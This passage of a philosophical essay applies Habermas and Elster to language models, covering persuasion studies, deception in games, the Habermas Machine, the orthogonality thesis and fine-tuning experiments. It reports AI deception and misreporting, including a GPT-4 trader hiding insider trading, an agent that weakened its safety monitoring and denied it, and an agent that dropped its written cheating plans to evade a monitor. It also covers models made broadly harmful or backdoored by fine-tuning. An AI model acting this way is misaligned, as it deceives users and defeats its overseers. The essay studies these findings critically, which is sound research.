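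These models seem mostly to have treated the announcement as irrelevant. In Brandom's terms, they did not record it as a commitment of their own. A human liar has to keep his promise in mind, if only to hide that he is breaking it. Ignoring the announcement is therefore a different failing from strategic deception, and for Habermas perhaps a more basic one, since such an agent has not yet offered the warranty that a liar abuses. The researchers wrote the announcements themselves, which may have encouraged the models to ignore them.

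### Lying and persuading on request

Duffy and colleagues also tested different ways of persuading. A model played Turkey, which every other power regarded as an enemy, and had one round of messages to improve its position. Depending on the trial, the prompt told it to use reason, a sincere apology, a lie, or an appeal to empathy or fairness. Mistral Small played all the other powers. Lies and apologies won them over more often than reason did.

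Such a trial shows that models can lie when told to, but not what they would do without that instruction. A model that apologises because the prompt calls for a "sincere apology" is using the language of sincerity to improve its position, whether or not it has anything to regret. The trial also shows a weakness in the hearer, although only for one small model.

Other researchers have asked models to persuade people without telling them how. Dönmez and Falenska (2025), in *I understand your perspective*, took posts from ChangeMyView, an online forum. People there state an opinion, invite others to challenge it and give an award to anyone who changes their mind. Three older models, Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5 Turbo, wrote replies to the same posts. The prompt ended, "You have one chance to change my view."

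Classifiers then scored the replies for nine "social dimensions", including knowledge, trust, support, status and conflict. Dönmez and Falenska, who call these illocutionary intents, found that the models conveyed most of them more often than people did. The odds that a model's reply conveyed support were about 6.5 times the odds for a human comment that had changed someone's mind. Nearly every model reply conveyed trust, often by opening with a phrase like the one in the paper's title. But the models conveyed less knowledge and less similarity, the two dimensions most closely linked to success among human commenters.

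In 83 of 100 comparisons, paid readers thought GPT-3.5's reply was more likely to change the poster's view than a human reply that had changed it. The readers were guessing how the poster would react, so this is not evidence that GPT-3.5's replies would have changed the poster's view.

Dönmez and Falenska present their results as evidence that models can engage in nuanced communicative action, but the results don't support this in Habermas's sense of the term. Their paper describes illocutionary force as a capacity to influence a listener's perspective, which Austin and Habermas would call perlocutionary. "I understand your perspective" does raise a claim to sincerity, but a classifier can detect only the phrase, not whether it is sincere. A salesman might use the same words to make a customer less wary.

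More recent studies measured effects on people directly. Hackenburg and colleagues reported in June 2026, in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, that AI systems were more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. These results don't show whether the systems persuaded people with better reasons or by other means, and a charity benefits equally from a donation in either case.

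Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla compared covert and open persuasion in a November 2026 experiment with 3,160 people, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. A chatbot covertly argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, this had moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points after a single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly.

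The speaker who put her case openly did far better than the one who hid her aim, but this may not support Habermas, because the amount of argument differed too. The hidden persuader had to wait for the subject to come up, while the open one could spend a whole conversation on it. The experiment is reassuring about slow, concealed pressure on political opinions, but we can infer little from it about a lie that needs to work only once, such as a false report that a task is finished.

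### Lies nobody asked for

The best evidence about an agent's own tendencies would be a lie that neither the rules nor an instruction encourages. Shi and colleagues cite a 2023 market simulation in which Jérémy Scheurer and colleagues had GPT-4 act as a stock trader under pressure to perform. The model received an insider tip and traded on it, although it had been told that management disapproved of insider trading. When it reported to its manager, it consistently hid the real reason for the trade. Nobody had told it to lie, but the researchers had built a situation in which a lie was the obvious next step in the story.

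In a more recent case from outside the laboratory, OpenAI described in October 2026 an agent that had weakened its own safety monitoring and then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation.

A lie of this kind could come from at least four sources. The agent may be playing a role that it knows from human text, in which traders in trouble hide what they did. It may be taking an instruction, such as "maximise your payout", further than its writer intended. Training may have rewarded similar behaviour. Or the agent may have a goal of its own that telling the truth would endanger. The words can be the same in all four cases, so a transcript alone rarely shows which explanation is right.

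The same model lied as an impostor but almost never as a crewmate. This could be role-play, but an agent that lied only to win would behave the same way, because crewmates have little to gain by lying. A better test would give some crewmates a reason to lie, or let some impostors win by telling the truth. An agent playing the role of an impostor should then keep lying even when lying makes it lose.

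Golechha and Garriga-Alonso also looked inside the models. They trained a probe, a simple statistical test on a model's internal activity, using examples in which the prompt told a model to pretend to be dishonest. When the probe compared a deceptive statement from *Among Us* with an honest one, it ranked the deceptive one higher more than 95% of the time. The lies in the game evidently have something in common with lies told on request. The probe may be detecting that the model is acting a part, or only that the model has registered the statement as false, which any liar would need to do.

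The effect of reward is easier to isolate, because researchers can compare a model before and after training. They did this with the negotiating model of 2017, which learned to feign interest in worthless items after its developers began to reward it for what it won. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso found a link between reinforcement learning and deception, but their evidence is weaker because they compared finished models, which differ in many other ways. The companies that made those models had also presumably not rewarded them for winning at *Among Us*.

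These sources matter because each would lead to different behaviour after the game. An agent that lied because it was playing an impostor should answer truthfully when someone asks afterwards what it did. An agent that was following an instruction should stop lying when the instruction changes. An agent with a goal of its own would have a reason to keep lying, including to researchers, as long as the truth could hinder that goal.

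## Does arguing in public restrain strategic speakers?

A politician, like an agent with its own goal, often has something to gain by lying, yet political speeches are full of appeals to fairness and the common good. The Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster thinks that even insincere appeals change the outcomes politicians get. If he is right, an audience can restrain a strategic speaker without changing what the speaker wants.

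### The civilizing force of hypocrisy

Elster (2005), in *L'usage stratégique de l'argumentation*, the French version of a 1995 essay, assumes that everyone in an assembly is rational and cares only about their own interest or their group's. He admits this is unrealistic, but he uses it to ask why such people would argue, and so raise validity claims, when they could bargain with threats and promises that need only be credible.

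He gives several reasons why self-interested speakers appeal to principle. Members with no stake in a question may be open to a principle, so each side has to offer them one. A speaker who seems to be acting on principle is hard to push into a compromise, which helps people who have little else to bargain with. Colleagues may also punish anyone who openly argues from self-interest. So speakers look for a principle that would justify roughly what they want.

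Elster's *Alchemies of the Mind* (1997) describes two limits on how a strategic speaker can use principles in public. Under the imperfection constraint, a justification that fits the speaker's interest too well arouses suspicion. Under the consistency constraint, a speaker who has used a principle hurts his standing if he drops it when it becomes inconvenient.

One of Elster's examples is a tax cut. Suppose, with invented numbers, rich members want a cut worth 100 million. If they argue that everyone will benefit eventually and propose giving the whole sum to the rich, the proposal has a 10% chance of passing and is worth 10 million to them on average. If half goes to poorer households, the chance rises to 50%, and the rich can expect 25 million. A cut for the poor alone might have a 90% chance but would give the rich nothing. Selfish members should therefore propose the even split. Elster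 calls this effect the civilizing force of hypocrisy.

Arguing in public can be a weak restraint on strategic speakers. In the 1920s, Yale University wanted to admit fewer Jewish students, but a scandal at Harvard had made open quotas embarrassing. Yale instead adopted a policy of geographical diversity, which reduced admissions from New York, where many Jewish applicants lived. The policy discriminated less precisely than a quota, since it could help a Jewish applicant from Milwaukee, but it was much harder to challenge.

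Elster says that insincere appeals to the public interest are parasitic on sincere ones, because nobody would gain by making them if nobody cared about the public interest. This is close to the population version of Habermas's parasitism thesis and has similar limits. Elster grants that a few sincere people may be enough to lead many others to imitate them. A hypocrite needs only a widespread belief that such people exist.

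### Philadelphia and Paris

Elster's main cases are the Federal Convention, which wrote the United States Constitution in Philadelphia in 1787, and the French Constituent Assembly of 1789–1791. The Americans debated in secret, while the French debated in front of spectators who constantly interrupted them.

Elster's *Forces and Mechanisms in the Constitution-Making Process* describes how the American states argued over Senate seats. Small states wanted the same number of votes as large ones, and large states wanted votes in proportion to population. Both sides appealed to equality, the small states to equality between states and the large ones to equality between voters. Each side could defend its interests with a respectable principle, so having to argue from principle did little to settle the dispute.

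The delegates also disguised threats. Gunning Bedford of Delaware said that if the large states dissolved the union, the small ones would find "some foreign ally of more honor and good faith". He added that he didn't mean to intimidate anyone and was only describing a natural consequence. Gouverneur Morris replied that if persuasion did not unite the country, the sword would. Both sides later presented these remarks as warnings, meaning predictions about events outside the speaker's control. This framing invites listeners to ask whether the prediction is true rather than whether the speaker would carry out a threat.

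The southern delegates made little appeal to principle when they defended slavery. They threatened to leave the union and warned that their states might not ratify a constitution that went against them. Elster thinks a public debate might have forced them to be less blunt, but he doesn't suggest that it would have freed any slaves.

In Paris, every speaker appealed to the public interest, but many did not say what they thought. Radical deputies insisted on roll-call votes, which allowed people to circulate lists of those who had opposed radical measures. Some deputies feared for their lives and spoke and voted against their convictions. Elster attributes the defeat of proposals for a second chamber and an absolute royal veto largely to this fear.

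So speakers hide whatever their audience is prepared to punish. The Paris crowd made deputies hide their selfish interests, but also their honest opinions. The comparison can't isolate the effect of publicity, since the assemblies also differed in size and only the French one sat between royal troops and an angry capital. It does show that "arguing in public" covers two different situations, one where listeners want a good reason and one where they want a particular answer.

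### Governments caught by their own words

Political scientists have applied similar ideas to governments, which often argue in public but rarely before a judge. In *Let's Argue!* (2000), Thomas Risse describes how a government accused of torture may first deny the charge and then make a small concession, such as signing a treaty, to quieten its critics. It then has to argue about whether its conduct complies with the treaty. Risse calls this argumentative self-entrapment. He is closer to Habermas than Elster is, because he thinks some officials eventually come to accept the norms they first invoked insincerely.

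Frank Schimmelfennig's *The Community Trap* (2001) describes how public argument can restrain governments without changing what they want. After 1989, the former communist countries of central and eastern Europe asked to join what became the European Union. Several member governments expected to lose farm and regional subsidies to the newcomers and preferred to offer them trade agreements instead. But western governments had for decades described their community as open to all European democracies, a commitment that required little of them while Soviet power kept the eastern countries out. Supporters of enlargement reminded them of these statements. The reluctant governments could not openly put subsidies first without losing credibility as members of the community, and eight former communist countries joined in 2004.

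The political scientists Andrew Moravcsik and Milada Vachudova argued that the existing members had more to gain than to lose, through trade and stability. That may be true of the Union as a whole, but each government had a veto, and the overall gain doesn't explain why those with the most to lose didn't use it. Rhetoric is one possible explanation and concessions over money are another. The trap also has limits. Similar arguments helped Turkey obtain membership talks in 2005, but the talks later stalled.

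In *Twisting Tongues and Twisting Arms* (2007), Ronald Krebs and Patrick Jackson argue that a speaker wins by leaving opponents without a reply that the audience would accept. Their account sets aside what anyone privately believes. Their example is the Druze, an Arabic-speaking minority in Israel whose men serve in the army. Druze leaders demanded equal rights on the basis of that service, and Jewish politicians who had linked citizenship to military service found the demand hard to reject.

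Krebs and Jackson call it rhetorical coercion when a speaker makes an opponent give in by leaving him no presentable reply. For Habermas, the opponent has not agreed to anything. But the method works only if the audience treats some replies as bad, so the coercer relies on other people's sense of what counts as a reason.

### Lobbyists in private and framers in public

Daniel Naurin tested the effect of publicity more directly in *Deliberation Behind Closed Doors* (2007). He compared what business lobbyists wrote to the European Commission in confidence with what they wrote for the public, and found no civilising effect of publicity. If there were one, the confidential letters should have been more openly selfish, but the lobbyists relied heavily on appeals to the public interest in private too.

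A likely reason is that an official has to defend her decision to colleagues and needs arguments she can repeat to them. She can't do much with a letter saying that a rule would hurt a company's profits. Naurin's result counts against the idea that lobbyists present interests as principles only when they have a public audience. They may still need a listener who must answer to somebody else.

Publicity can also make people worse at arguing. James Madison, the delegate whose notes are the best record of the Philadelphia debates, later said that members who had committed themselves publicly would have felt bound to stand their ground, whereas in secret each "was open to the force of argument". The consistency constraint that holds a hypocrite to a useful principle also keeps an honest person from correcting a mistake. Damele's *Argumentative Hypocrisy and Constituent Debates* quotes Elster's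 remark that "the outward form of truthfulness is consistency". A speaker who changes his mind for a good reason can therefore seem insincere.

This is most likely when speakers announce a position before hearing the other side, or when their supporters would see a concession as a betrayal. Rivals may also try to outdo each other. In Paris, parties competed to sound more radical and then could not retreat from positions they had adopted as a tactic.

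Meeting in private also makes it easier to trade interests. Elster would ideally choose argument in private, but he thinks privacy tends to turn argument into bargaining, so he recommends a mixture of closed committees and public sessions. Italy's Constituent Assembly of 1946–47 worked this way. Damele describes how Amintore Fanfani, a Christian Democrat, signed a motion to keep general political programmes out of the constitution, then partly came round to the communist leader's case for including them. This happened in a closed commission, and Damele thinks this change of position would have been very difficult in a public session.

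### Who holds a model to its reasons?

Elster's speakers restrain themselves because listeners remember what they said, a bad reputation would hurt them, and somebody can punish them. A language model's situation differs in all three respects.

A minister who promises higher subsidies to farmers and lower ones to taxpayers can expect a journalist to remember both promises and notice the conflict. A chatbot talks to millions of people separately, and none of them sees what it told the others. Developers may keep the transcripts, but someone has to compare them to find inconsistencies. Inconsistent answers mainly hurt the reputation of the product and the company, so the company has a reason to keep answers consistent whether or not the model has one. Developers can also retrain the model, which is a stronger sanction than voting a minister out. It is much less clear that a model adjusts what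 it says to avoid retraining, as a minister does to avoid losing an election.

Researchers can make comparisons that users can't. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Iván Arcuschin and colleagues asked models pairs of questions, such as whether one river is longer than another and whether the second is longer than the first. Some models answered yes to both or no to both, with a plausible argument each time. GPT-4o mini did this in 13% of pairs, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet did it in 0.04% when it reasoned at length before answering. The better models were very consistent on simple factual comparisons, even without an audience to enforce consistency.

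A consistent reason may still not be the real one. Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. When a hint had evidently changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its written reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39%. In the other cases, the written reasoning supported the hinted answer on other grounds.

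This wouldn't settle the matter for Elster. His hypocrites also hide their real reasons, but their hypocrisy does some good because the reasons they give limit what they can propose. So the important question about a model is whether its stated reasons limit what it does.

In one experiment at OpenAI, scrutiny of an agent's reasoning often failed to stop it from cheating. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Bowen Baker and colleagues studied an agent that had learned to pass programming tests without solving the problems. It often wrote down its plan to cheat. When the researchers used a second model to detect and penalise these plans, the agent learned to leave them out and often went on cheating. The penalty produced hypocrisy without the civilising force. The rich members in the tax example have to change the proposal itself, because their audience can see who gets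 the money. The agent's penalty depended on what it wrote, so it could avoid the penalty by changing only the words.

Hiding a plan is harder when the model needs to write it out. Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind found in 2025 that models struggled to evade a monitor on tasks too difficult to do without written reasoning. In the Stanford example, by contrast, a model can follow the hint without writing anything about it. Written reasons are therefore better evidence when the model needs them to get the answer. Models more capable than those of 2025 may be able to do more without written reasoning.

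None of this reasoning is public argument in Elster's sense, since a model often writes it before it addresses anyone. But an agent that negotiates for a company over several months could meet all three of his conditions if its partners kept records, shared them and could take their business elsewhere. It would then have a strategic reason to choose principles it could accept being held to later, though it would lose that reason in a deal nobody else could see.

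### A machine for finding common ground

A model can also help people who are arguing. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes the Habermas Machine, a mediator built at Google DeepMind. About five people privately write their opinions on a question, such as whether Britain should lower the voting age to 16. The machine drafts statements for the whole group, and the members rank them. They then privately write criticisms of the winning statement, and the machine drafts revised statements for another vote.

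The machine consists of two language models. One writes many candidate statements, and the other predicts how each member would rank them, based on what that member has written. The machine then runs a simulated election on the predicted rankings, using a voting rule that prevents near-identical candidates from splitting the vote, and gives the group the winning statement.

In 75 groups, Tessler and colleagues compared the machine with a human mediator, a participant they had trained and offered a bonus for winning statements. Group members preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. The mediators were not professionals, and the comparison left out the round of criticism. In the paper's summary, they also report that the machine was perceived as fairer, but outside judges saw no significant difference in how fairly the two kinds of statement summarised the group's opinions, or in whether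 they included the minority view.

The process also brought people closer together. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the gap between the shares of a group on each side, so a group split three to two scores 20 points and a group split four to one scores 60. Agreement rose by about eight points on average. One person changing sides in a divided group of five moves the score by 40 points, so the average rise equals about one net change of side in every five discussions. In a separate experiment, people who only read each other's opinions didn't move closer together.

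The machine's statements reflected minority opinions as well as the majority's. Minorities made up 29% of divided groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones. Tessler and colleagues later ran the process with 200 people chosen to represent the British population. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, while opinions on Brexit did not change.

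The obvious objection is that the machine selects text it predicts people will endorse, and people can endorse a text without being convinced by reasons. Like the scoring models used in post-training, the second model learns only what people prefer, so the machine would choose vague or flattering wording if that won more votes. Members also never question one another. Someone who objects gets a new draft, but nobody has to answer the objection.

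Some of the results weaken this objection. Members preferred revised statements from a machine that had read their criticisms to statements from one that had not, so the content of the criticisms mattered. And people can endorse a text for good reasons even if a machine chose it by predicting their votes, just as they can be right to accept a compromise drafted by an ambitious politician. But the machine can't provide evidence that they did, because approval ratings look the same whether a statement convinced people or merely gave them nothing to object to.

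Damele describes an agreement of the second kind in Italy. Christian Democrats wanted the constitution to make marriage indissoluble, and the left opposed this. Leaders of the two sides settled on a draft that described the family as a "natural society" and left out indissolubility. Each side could read the phrase in its own way, so they had agreed on little beyond the wording. One could test whether the Habermas Machine produces such agreements by asking group members separately what their statement implies for a case they had not discussed. If they had agreed only on the wording, their answers should differ.

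Private mediation also removes the pressures that Elster describes. Participants don't have to posture for supporters and can change their minds without penalty, but they also don't have to defend exaggerated opinions, and the machine does not check facts. Tessler and colleagues say that participants must be willing to contribute in good faith, whereas Elster's mechanism was meant to work without it. In a follow-up, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (2025), Tessler, Evans and colleagues suggest that such systems could ease the conflict between wide participation, equality and serious discussion, though they think this needs further technical, empirical and theoretical work.

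Other critics object to the project itself. *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, argues that AI should strengthen the human relationships in democratic participation. Alexandros Schismenos regards the machine as an example of the technocratic thinking that Habermas opposed. This criticism seems too harsh if a group uses the statement as a draft to argue over, but it would be fair if a government used the approval ratings to declare the argument finished.

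## What follows for the claim that any goal can go with any level of intelligence

External pressure from an audience can sometimes restrain a strategic speaker. Habermas's theory suggests the stronger possibility that an agent intelligent enough to argue about anything would have to let others argue about its goals too. If so, the orthogonality thesis is false or at least misleading.

### What Bostrom claims

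In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) pictures a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other, and claims that almost every point on it represents a possible agent. One such agent might be a brilliant planner that wants only to count the grains of sand on a beach. He qualifies the claim with "more or less any" because there are a few exceptions. A very simple system couldn't hold a very complicated goal, and an intelligent agent that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

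Bostrom notes that the thesis doesn't mean a given combination of intelligence and goal would be easy to build. He also thinks people can often predict what an actual agent will want. They might know what its designers intended, or that it inherited its motives from a human whose brain was copied. A claim about which goals a particular training method tends to produce is separate from the thesis, and evidence about language models bears mainly on that claim. A thousand well-behaved models wouldn't show that a highly intelligent agent can't have the goal of counting grains of sand.

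Bostrom guessed that it would be easier to give a machine a simple goal, such as counting sand, than human-like values. Language models have made this less obvious, because a model trained on human text can discuss fairness and promises in detail before anyone gives it a task. However, a system can discuss values without having them.

### An argument from language

The strongest Habermasian argument against the thesis, which no one seems to have made in print, might run like this:

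1. An agent needs language to be generally intelligent.
2. Mastering a language requires communicative competence.
3. A competent speaker answers for claims to truth, rightness and sincerity.
4. An agent that answers for the rightness of what it does has to open its goals to criticism.
5. So a fully intelligent agent cannot hold its goals beyond criticism.

Step 1 is plausible for people, who learn most of what they know from others. Programs such as AlphaZero play chess and Go far better than any person without using words, but they contain no information about the world beyond the board. Still, Bostrom allows for minds so alien that they have nothing like human beliefs or desires, and a solitary planner that learned physics by experiment isn't obviously impossible. Step 1 may well hold for any system people are likely to build soon, but no one has proved it for all possible minds, so the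 argument is already better suited to the training claim.

Step 2 is close to true by definition, and current models have much of the competence it mentions. The problem is that "answers for" in step 3 has two meanings. A press officer answers for a minister's decision by having a reply to every question about it, while the minister answers for it by changing course or resigning if the replies turn out to be bad. Communicative competence requires only the ability to give replies, as the press officer does, but step 4 needs an agent that behaves like the minister.

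Gregorčič (2024), in *Razmerje med človeško in umetno inteligenco v luči Habermasove teorije*, uses Habermas's theory to distinguish people from machines. Habermas opposed letting parents design their children's genes. He argued that a person's yes or no counts in a discussion only if she stands behind it, and that someone with designed genes might feel that another person was speaking through her. Gregorčič extends this worry to AI. If he is right, a designed agent could master a language and still be unable to answer for anything it said, so step 3 would fail for every artificial system.

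That seems hasty, because parents and teachers shape children too. Habermas objects to designing a child's genes partly because a person can examine her upbringing critically but would find it much harder to examine her genetic design this way. Whether a model can critically examine its own training is an open question, and the fact that someone designed it doesn't settle this.

### The trickster and the robber

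A confidence trickster is selling shares in a copper mine that doesn't exist. A cautious buyer asks to see a geologist's report. She also asks whether it is fair to offer such a risky investment to pensioners, and why he is selling if the mine is so good. Her questions challenge the truth, rightness and sincerity of what he has told her, and he answers them better than many honest brokers would. When she catches him in a slip, he apologises and corrects it. He has every skill an honest broker has, but nothing she could say would make him give up his plan.

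A defender of the argument could say that the trickster hasn't really mastered the language, because mastery includes commitment. Moral internalists argue similarly about morality. They hold that nobody can sincerely judge that she ought to do something without feeling some motivation to do it. In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung considers an amoralist, such as a professor who writes excellent papers on ethics but doesn't care about acting morally. Internalists usually reply that the professor isn't making genuine moral judgments. Dung points out that this reply offers no protection against a superintelligent system that says killing is wrong and then kills everyone. Internalism would imply only that the system hadn't meant what it said.

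The same problem arises for mastery. If mastery of a language includes commitment, the trickster has not mastered the language, but he can still plan, learn and persuade as well as anyone. Step 1 is then false, because an agent can have all the intelligence it needs without mastery in this demanding sense.

The trickster only pretends to accept the buyer's standards, but Steinhoff describes a bank robber who sincerely accepts that robbing banks is wrong and can explain why. The robber holds up the nearest bank with a bad conscience but no doubt that he is acting rationally. Habermas claims that someone who sees that a moral judgment is valid "knows he has no good reason to act otherwise". Steinhoff objects that moral reasons compete with other reasons, such as avoiding financial ruin, and that Habermas just assumes the moral ones must outweigh the others. Similarly, a person can rationally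 campaign for a norm and break it when it suits him.

The robber shows that accepting a claim to rightness doesn't settle what an agent will do. But his bad conscience suggests that the criticism mattered to him and was outweighed, so his goal isn't quite beyond criticism. The trickster, who has no bad conscience, is the better model for an agent with a fixed final goal.

### Is such an agent missing part of reason?

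A Habermasian could reply that the trickster is clever but not fully rational, because he can't question his own ends. Müller and Cannon's *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021) develops a related objection without relying on Habermas. It distinguishes instrumental intelligence, which is skill at reaching given goals, from the general intelligence that people have, which includes the ability to step back from a task and ask whether it is worth doing. For example, a person playing chess with a small child may decide that the point is for both to enjoy the game, and let the child win.

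Müller and Cannon accept the orthogonality thesis for instrumental intelligence, but they criticize the argument that uses it to show that AI could wipe out humanity. That argument also assumes a system that surpasses people in virtually every field, which they take to mean general intelligence. They conclude that the argument is invalid because it uses "intelligence" in two senses.

Müller and Cannon illustrate the problem with an imaginary program whose only goal is to win at Go. People who worry about such systems say it could work out that it can't win if someone turns it off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. Müller and Cannon ask why it couldn't also conclude that some things matter more than winning at Go. They find it arbitrary to assume the program could have the first kind of thought but not the second.

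Another of their examples is less convincing. They compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who keeps redefining the problem and may give up a battle to win the war. But this general revises only subgoals, as Bostrom expects any intelligent agent to do, and never questions the aim of winning the war. A general who decided that the war was unjust would be a better example of questioning a final goal.

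Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that the Go program could consider any thought that people can. But it would have to judge any new goal by its current one, which is the only standard it has. If an AI that wants to make as many paperclips as possible considers preserving ecosystems instead, it will judge which goal leads to more paperclips, and so will nearly always keep its own. Häggström allows for exceptions. If a more powerful AI threatened to destroy every paperclip unless the first one changed its goal, and promised it a huge number of paperclips if it did, changing would lead to more paperclips.

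Bostrom mentions a more ordinary exception that matters more for communication. An agent may lose good deals because nobody trusts it to keep its side of a bargain. It then has a strategic reason to make keeping its promises a final goal, but only if others can inspect its goals. The adviser on commission, who would have gained by binding herself to the truth, would benefit from such a change.

Häggström also argues that the Go program would reject the statement "Killing all humans has negative utility", because to the program "negative utility" means winning fewer games. Habermas's emphasis on shared language helps answer this argument. A system that learned English from people has also learned that "wrong" doesn't mean "bad for my results at Go", and it would be misusing the word if it used it that way. Häggström's other reply is stronger. The program could agree that killing people breaks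 the Ten Commandments or reduces happiness, and still kill them because its only goal is to win at Go.

He concedes that his reasoning would fail if there were objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover them, and knowing them compelled such an agent to act on them. In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, 65% of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards objective moral truths, and 41% towards internalism about moral motivation. Habermas's discourse principle offers something like the first two conditions but not the third, because Habermas admits that moral insight alone is a weak motive.

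Bostrom anticipated the objection that an agent with a fixed goal would be irrational. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain unless it will fall on a Tuesday. Bostrom grants that this indifference may be irrational, but the man could still be excellent at planning. An agent that can't question its final goal may likewise lack part of reason. That would affect whether we call it rational, but not whether it could exist or how much it could do.

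According to Dung, a critic would need to show that an agent can't have or learn certain abilities without having particular final goals. The philosopher Peter Railton suggests a connection of this kind, in which sensitivity to evidence and sensitivity to moral considerations develop together, and cites the cognitive deficits of psychopaths. Railton doesn't claim that an amoral superintelligence is impossible, so his proposal supports only a claim about what training tends to produce. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) makes the stronger claim that evolved intelligence always carries values, since what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive. That may be true of animals, but needing food doesn't commit an organism to arguing honestly, and language models didn't have to find food in order to learn.

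### What a liar owes to honest speakers

How far the parasitism thesis also limits strategic agents depends on the way in which they need communicative speech. If the dependence is conceptual, a liar must understand what sincerity is, but this gives him no motive to be sincere. If each lie depended on a communicative act, the agent would have to perform or exploit such an act to deceive anyone, but it could do so for its own ends. If the dependence is developmental, somebody's sincere speech helped to form the agent. This gives some reason to expect that training on human text will produce habits of honest speech, though later training could change them.

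Lying depends on most people being honest, but this doesn't stop any individual from lying, just as a fare dodger's dependence on paying passengers doesn't make him buy a ticket. A language model could exploit other people's honesty without ever making a true statement itself. It learned language largely from manuals, letters and reference works whose writers meant what they wrote, and people may believe it because most of what they read is true.

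In the earlier example of a town where 800 of 1,000 daily messages were true, one new human liar hardly mattered, but an agent can send as many messages as it likes. If it adds 66 false ones a day, the share of true messages stays just above the 75% needed to make listening worthwhile, and people who can't tell the messages apart will sensibly keep listening. If it adds 67, the share falls below 75% and listening is no longer worthwhile. An agent that speaks to everyone can therefore destroy the trust it exploits, so it has a strategic reason to ration its lies, though not to stop lying.

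### Training a model to write bad code

We need experiments to find out whether training on human text produces any commitment to honest argument. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) treats language models' moral understanding as a reason to doubt that training will give them drastically wrong goals. Any current model can explain, for example, why an agent that is supposed to open chests shouldn't just collect keys. Such understanding is a good reason to expect fewer misunderstandings, but it is weak evidence about their motives, because the trickster could give the same explanation.

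Dung thinks reinforcement learning already separates goals from ability, because developers can train the same system to excel at maximizing nearly any reward. Some game-playing systems learned to move in circles forever because this earned points. He leaves open whether training on an arbitrary reward could produce a wide range of real-world abilities.

*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes a more revealing experiment, first reported in 2025. The researchers took OpenAI's GPT-4o and trained it further ("fine-tuned" it) on a small set of 6,000 requests for programming help, each answered with code that contained a security flaw and no warning about it. Afterwards, the model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as expected. But it also gave harmful or hostile answers to ordinary questions in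 about 20% of cases, compared with none before. When a user said he was bored, for example, it suggested looking in the medicine cabinet for expired drugs that could make him feel woozy. With the more capable GPT-4.1, the rate of harmful or hostile answers was about 50%.

The control experiments matter most for Habermas's distinction. Betley and colleagues trained another copy of the model on the same insecure code, but this time the user asked for it, for instance for a computer security class. That copy did not become broadly hostile. In the original examples, the assistant pretends to help while secretly harming the user, which is concealed strategic action. In the control, the same code is an honest answer to a request. So the change in behaviour seems to depend on whether the assistant deceives the user, not just on what the answer contains. The researchers similarly suggest that the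 assistant's apparent intent is what matters.

*Emergent Misalignment*, the original 2025 paper, also reports that researchers could make the model misbehave only when a trigger appeared. Someone who didn't know about the trigger would not have noticed the bad behaviour.

### Why dispositions come in bundles

Training a model to write insecure code changed more than its code, which suggests that a model's habits are not all independent. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) offers an explanation. It found that harmful training in four unrelated fields drew on a shared pattern of internal activity that was present before the fine-tuning. Removing this pattern during fine-tuning reduced the rate of broadly harmful answers from 27.7% to 0.0%. Adding it to a model with no harmful training produced such answers up to 45.4% of the time.

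This makes sense for a system that learned from human writing. In stories and news reports, a character who secretly sabotages a customer's software is also likely to lie about other things. A model may therefore learn to act like such a character more easily than it learns to write bad code and behave well otherwise. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes supporting research in which the broad change was more stable than a narrow one and fitted the training data better.

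Post-training can't be the whole explanation. Betley and colleagues found a similar effect in a model that had only been pretrained, although they had to put their questions inside a programming task to get usable answers. The bundles therefore probably come at least partly from human text. This gives the Habermasian some support, since a model that learns to speak from people also learns that deceiving someone goes with other kinds of bad conduct. But the model learns to play both the deceiver and the honest helper.

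These experiments may also exaggerate how easily a model changes. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) mentions the criticism that developers don't normally train a model on only one narrow kind of example. Betley and colleagues report that when other researchers mixed insecure code with harmless examples, the broad effect appeared only when at least 75% of the mixture was insecure code.

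### Does the model become less capable?

It matters for the orthogonality thesis whether a model keeps its abilities after such a change in conduct. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight models on each of 13 harmful datasets. They measured capability with science questions, mathematics problems and tests of following instructions, and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, on subjects outside the training data. They expressed each change in bad behaviour as a share of the possible increase, so a model that went from misbehaving in 50% of cases to 70% would score 0.4.

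| Model | Average shift towards bad behaviour | Shift towards deception | Change in capability (points) | Change in coherent answers (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.641 | −6.7 | −23.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.446 | −1.7 | −11.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | 0.408 | +1.0 | −26.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | 0.587 | +1.3 | −14.2 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | 0.583 | −5.9 | −16.7 |
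| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | 0.334 | +0.6 | −12.9 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.425 | +0.3 | −0.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.005 | +0.2 | −0.1 |

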